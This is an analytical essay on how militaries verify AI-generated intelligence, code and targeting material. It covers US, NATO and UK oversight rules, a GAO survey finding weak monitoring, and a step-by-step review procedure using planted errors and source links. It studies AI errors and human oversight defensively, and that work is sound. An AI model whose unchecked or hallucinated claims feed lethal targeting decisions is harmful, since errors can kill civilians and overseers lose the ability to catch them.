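The Pentagon has written a much more specific rule for software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review it for subtle bugs and logical errors as rigorously as human-written code, and a person must approve any change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Recording the model and treating its output as unverified would work equally well for an intelligence report, although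 code is easier to test because a developer can run it.

| Rule | What a person must do | Check or approval? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Exercise judgement over the use of force | Approval |
| US targeting doctrine, 2018 version | Vet the intelligence, then validate the target | Both |
| US intelligence directives 203 and 206 | Cite and describe sources | Makes a check possible |
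| Additional Protocol I | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Check, with no set method |
| UK targeting doctrine (the advisers' part) | Take legal and policy advice | Approval |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Take responsibility for the application's use | Neither, for a single output |
| Pentagon software instruction, 2026 | Review all AI-generated code | Both, for code |

### What officials say happens

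Officials told Lillis and Cohen that the US has no single standard for verifying AI output. The Indian Express reports that this is partly because agencies adopted AI separately, with different systems under different rules. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* quotes a person familiar with current policy as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. CNN's sources also raised the concerns already mentioned about time pressure and younger analysts' trust in AI.

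In March 2026, a former senior military official who had helped deploy AI in combat settings gave a similar account in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp or monitoring how AI affected them. The former official thought such safeguards might not exist yet because of the urgency. The official said that about two weeks into a conflict, a force has worked through its prepared list and commanders demand new targets. The officers who described Lavender said the Israeli army approved wide use of its list at about the same point in the war.

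The suppliers may not know how well their models perform in these roles. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company worried most that it hadn't validated its model for compiling target lists. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. The former military official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users.

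Some serving commanders share these concerns. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's command for modernising its forces, told Defense One that staff need to be able to critique what AI gives them. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops must be very careful about how they use AI in lethal force, AP reported in June.

Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that LLMs make different people's writing more alike, which removes clues about who wrote a text. An officer who knows that one colleague exaggerates and another is careful normally reads their reports differently. If both use the same chatbot, the officer loses that information even when every report carries the right name.

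At a congressional hearing on 16 September, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Those quoted were outside experts and advocates, so the hearing is better evidence of their arguments than of what officers do.

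This testimony is very weak evidence about error rates. If younger analysts, for example, write 80 per cent of all AI-assisted reports, they will be responsible for about 80 per cent of the known errors even if they check as carefully as their seniors. An official who recalls ten incidents will then remember about eight involving a young analyst, and may conclude that youth was the cause. The claim about younger analysts could still be true, but establishing it would require counting the reports each group wrote and auditing both sets.

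### A survey of ten projects

The closest thing to a recent survey covers people who build military AI, not those who check its output. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, which GAO published on 14 October.

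Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said its requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, an armed force can't find out how often its system makes false claims or how often users catch them.

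The survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is, because ten projects are too few to support an estimate for the Pentagon as a whole. Even if they were a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official could reasonably not know.

GAO's findings on staffing don't depend on a sample. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about these principles could hire ten people in 2023, but as of February 2026 only three of the posts were filled, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the principles come from a 2021 memo, not a binding instruction. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports a related complaint by Democratic lawmakers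 that the department has put adoption ahead of effective governance.

### Reliability or fit

People who agree that approval alone is too weak disagree about what to add. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces are asking the wrong question when they ask whether a model is reliable enough to trust. Pfaff accepts that this question works reasonably well for software that labels vehicles or summarises reports, because someone can verify the result. It works less well for plans and predictions, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a false pattern in the data.

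Pfaff would therefore judge the people, the software and their procedures together, by how well they fit the situation. In each round of decisions, a staff would consider whether the whole system picks up the relevant information, produces plausible explanations and revises them when events contradict them. These criteria describe well what a staff needs when working out an enemy's intentions, since a commander cannot learn from a benchmark score whether two brigades on the border are about to attack.

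But many plans that can't be verified as a whole depend on facts that can. Nobody can know what the enemy will do when a force crosses a river, but the staff can look up the bridge's load limit. If the model has invented that limit, even a staff that adapts quickly may not discover the mistake until the bridge gives way under a tank. Pfaff compares a successful staff to a predator, which can miss some prey as long as it catches enough to survive. The comparison fits targeting badly, because a single mistake about a house may kill the family in it.

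Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The earlier example supports this only in part. The reviewer caught a smaller share of the better model's false claims, but the number that got through still fell from 6 to 1.4 per 1,000. More errors would get through in total only if the staff used the better model for more than about four times as many claims. The better model could also do more harm if the staff began to use it for decisions where errors are more serious. Both seem likely once commanders trust a system, which is a good reason to limit the use of reliable models too.

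### Limits, qualifications and incident records

CSET proposes that commanders limit the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a decision-support system. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination for their role, and units would need regular certification. Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer to pass on new information and record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. These proposals are attractive mainly because armed forces already do similar things. CSET compares the officer's role to existing accident-reporting programmes, so a unit wouldn't have to invent a procedure.

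Limiting scope seems the most valuable of these measures, because it can keep a model away from tasks where nobody could check its answers. A narrow targeting tool is easier to limit than a general chatbot with more than a million users, who can ask it anything. A command could still refuse AI-drafted text in documents such as target files unless a named person has verified it.

Training and certification have more obvious weaknesses. Twenty hours of AI training didn't stop doctors from following planted errors, and if new models arrive as quickly as the Pentagon wants, a unit could spend much of the year using a system it isn't certified to use. Examiners could instead certify the unit's ability to catch false claims, rather than its knowledge of a particular model, by giving reviewers a set of reports with known errors after each update. This would take an afternoon instead of a course.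 The proposals also need staff, and the Pentagon hasn't filled its existing responsible AI posts.

### Redesigning oversight

The witnesses at the September hearing were surely right that a human in the loop doesn't remove the risk, and few defenders of human approval would claim that it does. The defenders' best argument is that a person who catches some errors is better than nobody, and that someone remains answerable for the decision. This is true as long as the person's presence doesn't lead others to check less, as adding a second reviewer sometimes does.

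The War on the Rocks article goes further and argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while using AI at machine speed. By its calculation, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. It therefore recommends that governments agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and that they use AI to improve the review itself. Software could find relevant precedents, warn that a strike would offend an ally, or act as a red team, looking for reasons why each proposed strike might be unlawful or unwise.

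The figure of 86 seconds is based on a single person or team making all the decisions one after another. If 20 reviewers were on duty and shared the work equally, each would have almost 29 minutes per strike. In practice they would have less, because they would also spend time reviewing targets they rejected. Still, an armed force that finds 86 seconds too short can hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets or automate the review.

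A red team made of software would have the same weakness as any model that checks another, so it would need different evidence, such as a recent image, and an instruction to look for signs that the target file was wrong. The article itself notes that software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees, and that questioning a model's reasoning can take up the time the model saved. It presents these as problems for designers to solve rather than as reasons to keep AI out of oversight.

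The article also makes a strong case for keeping records. After a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how an AI system came to nominate a target, investigators can't reconstruct a mistaken strike in the same way, and staff can't learn from it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes that the law treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring it under the rules on autonomous weapons. This would close a gap for systems like Maven. It would do less about errors like the one behind the report on the Chinese ship, which apparently came from an analyst's chatbot, not from targeting software.

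### One report, step by step

Much of this debate is about principles, so it helps to work out what a thorough check of one document would involve. Suppose a staff needs a report on the river crossing, with 20 factual claims drawn from ten intelligence reports. A person would take 90 minutes to read the material and write the report, while an AI system would draft it in 2 minutes. All times here are illustrative.

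The reviewer reads the ten original reports and notes the main points before opening the draft. At 2 minutes per report, this takes 20 minutes. The reviewer then has a view of the situation that wasn't influenced by the draft, and may notice omissions, which can't be found by following links. The experimental support for this step is weak, because the experiments in which people answered before hearing from an AI had no comparison group that didn't answer first.

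Next, the reviewer opens the draft, in which software has linked claims to source passages and shown the date of each passage. The claim that the trucks are too heavy for the bridge has two links, one to their weight and one to the load limit, so the reviewer can check the inference as well as the facts. The claim about the air-defence battery has no link. The reviewer remembers no battery from the reports, searches them again and removes the sentence. Checking all 20 claims at 1 minute each takes another 20 minutes. Opening the links is important because, in tests of models with web search, many claims went beyond the sources they cited. Nobody has published an experiment on whether links help officers catch more false claims.

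Every claim also carries a label with the model's name and version, the date, and the name of the person who checked it against its source. The label has to be part of the data so that it stays with a sentence copied into another report. Search software can then recognise two copies of one machine-written claim and avoid presenting them as two sources. Once the system adds labels automatically, they take none of the reviewer's time. No trial has tested such labels. Given the distrust of AI in the Israeli experiments, they could make readers doubt true claims as well as false ones. Naming the person who checked the claim may reduce this problem.

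The staff also needs to measure how well its reviewers perform, which it can do by planting errors in reports. This step has the best experimental support, from civilian experiments on planted targets and on feedback. An hour of practice a month adds an average of 1 minute per report if 60 reports are reviewed that month. Copies of old reports are the safest material, because reviewers might miss an error planted in a live report and pass it on. However, reviewers working on copies will know that they are being tested and will probably try harder than usual.

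A small number of planted errors can't measure an individual reviewer precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true detection rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. Sixteen reviewers with 20 errors each would give the 320 chances needed to measure the unit's average to within about 5 points, if the reviewers were similarly skilled.

Finally, the reviewer logs each false claim, including those removed before anyone else saw them, with the type of error and how it was found. If 2 per cent of claims are false and an entry takes 2 minutes, the log adds less than a minute per report on average. This step also lacks experimental evidence, but it would supply the numbers missing from press reports of AI errors.

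A log contains only the errors that somebody found, but two reviewers who work separately on the same reports can provide an estimate of the rest. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors are on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b ÷ c

Suppose two checks each find 14 errors, 10 of which are the same. The estimated total is 14 × 14 ÷ 10 = 19.6. Together the checks found 18 different errors, so about 1.6 probably remain unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

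The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If there are actually 20 errors and the correlation between the reviewers' misses is 0.5, both reviewers will find about 11.9 of the same errors, and together they will find 16.1. The formula then gives a total of about 16.5, which leaves only 0.4 unfound, when the real number is 3.9. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum, and a staff should combine it with the results from planted errors.

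| Step | Experimental support | Added time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Read the original reports first | Weak, with no comparison group | 20 minutes |
| Open a source link for every claim | Indirect, from tests of models | 20 minutes |
| Lasting label of machine origin | None | None once automatic |
| Planted errors with feedback | Good, but from civilian tasks | 1 minute |
| Incident log | None | Under 1 minute |

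Including the 2 minutes for drafting, the full procedure takes about 44 minutes, roughly half the time needed to write the report by hand. The saving is substantial, though much smaller than the drafting time alone would suggest. It would disappear if the reviewer needed more than about 3 minutes to check each claim, which could easily happen if the sources were on another network.

When a commander can't wait 44 minutes, the reviewer could skip the original reports and open the sources only for the five claims on which the decision depends, cutting the total to about 9 minutes. At a hallucination rate of 2 per cent, about a quarter of such reports would contain at least one false claim among the 15 left unchecked, though the labels would show the commander which claims those were.
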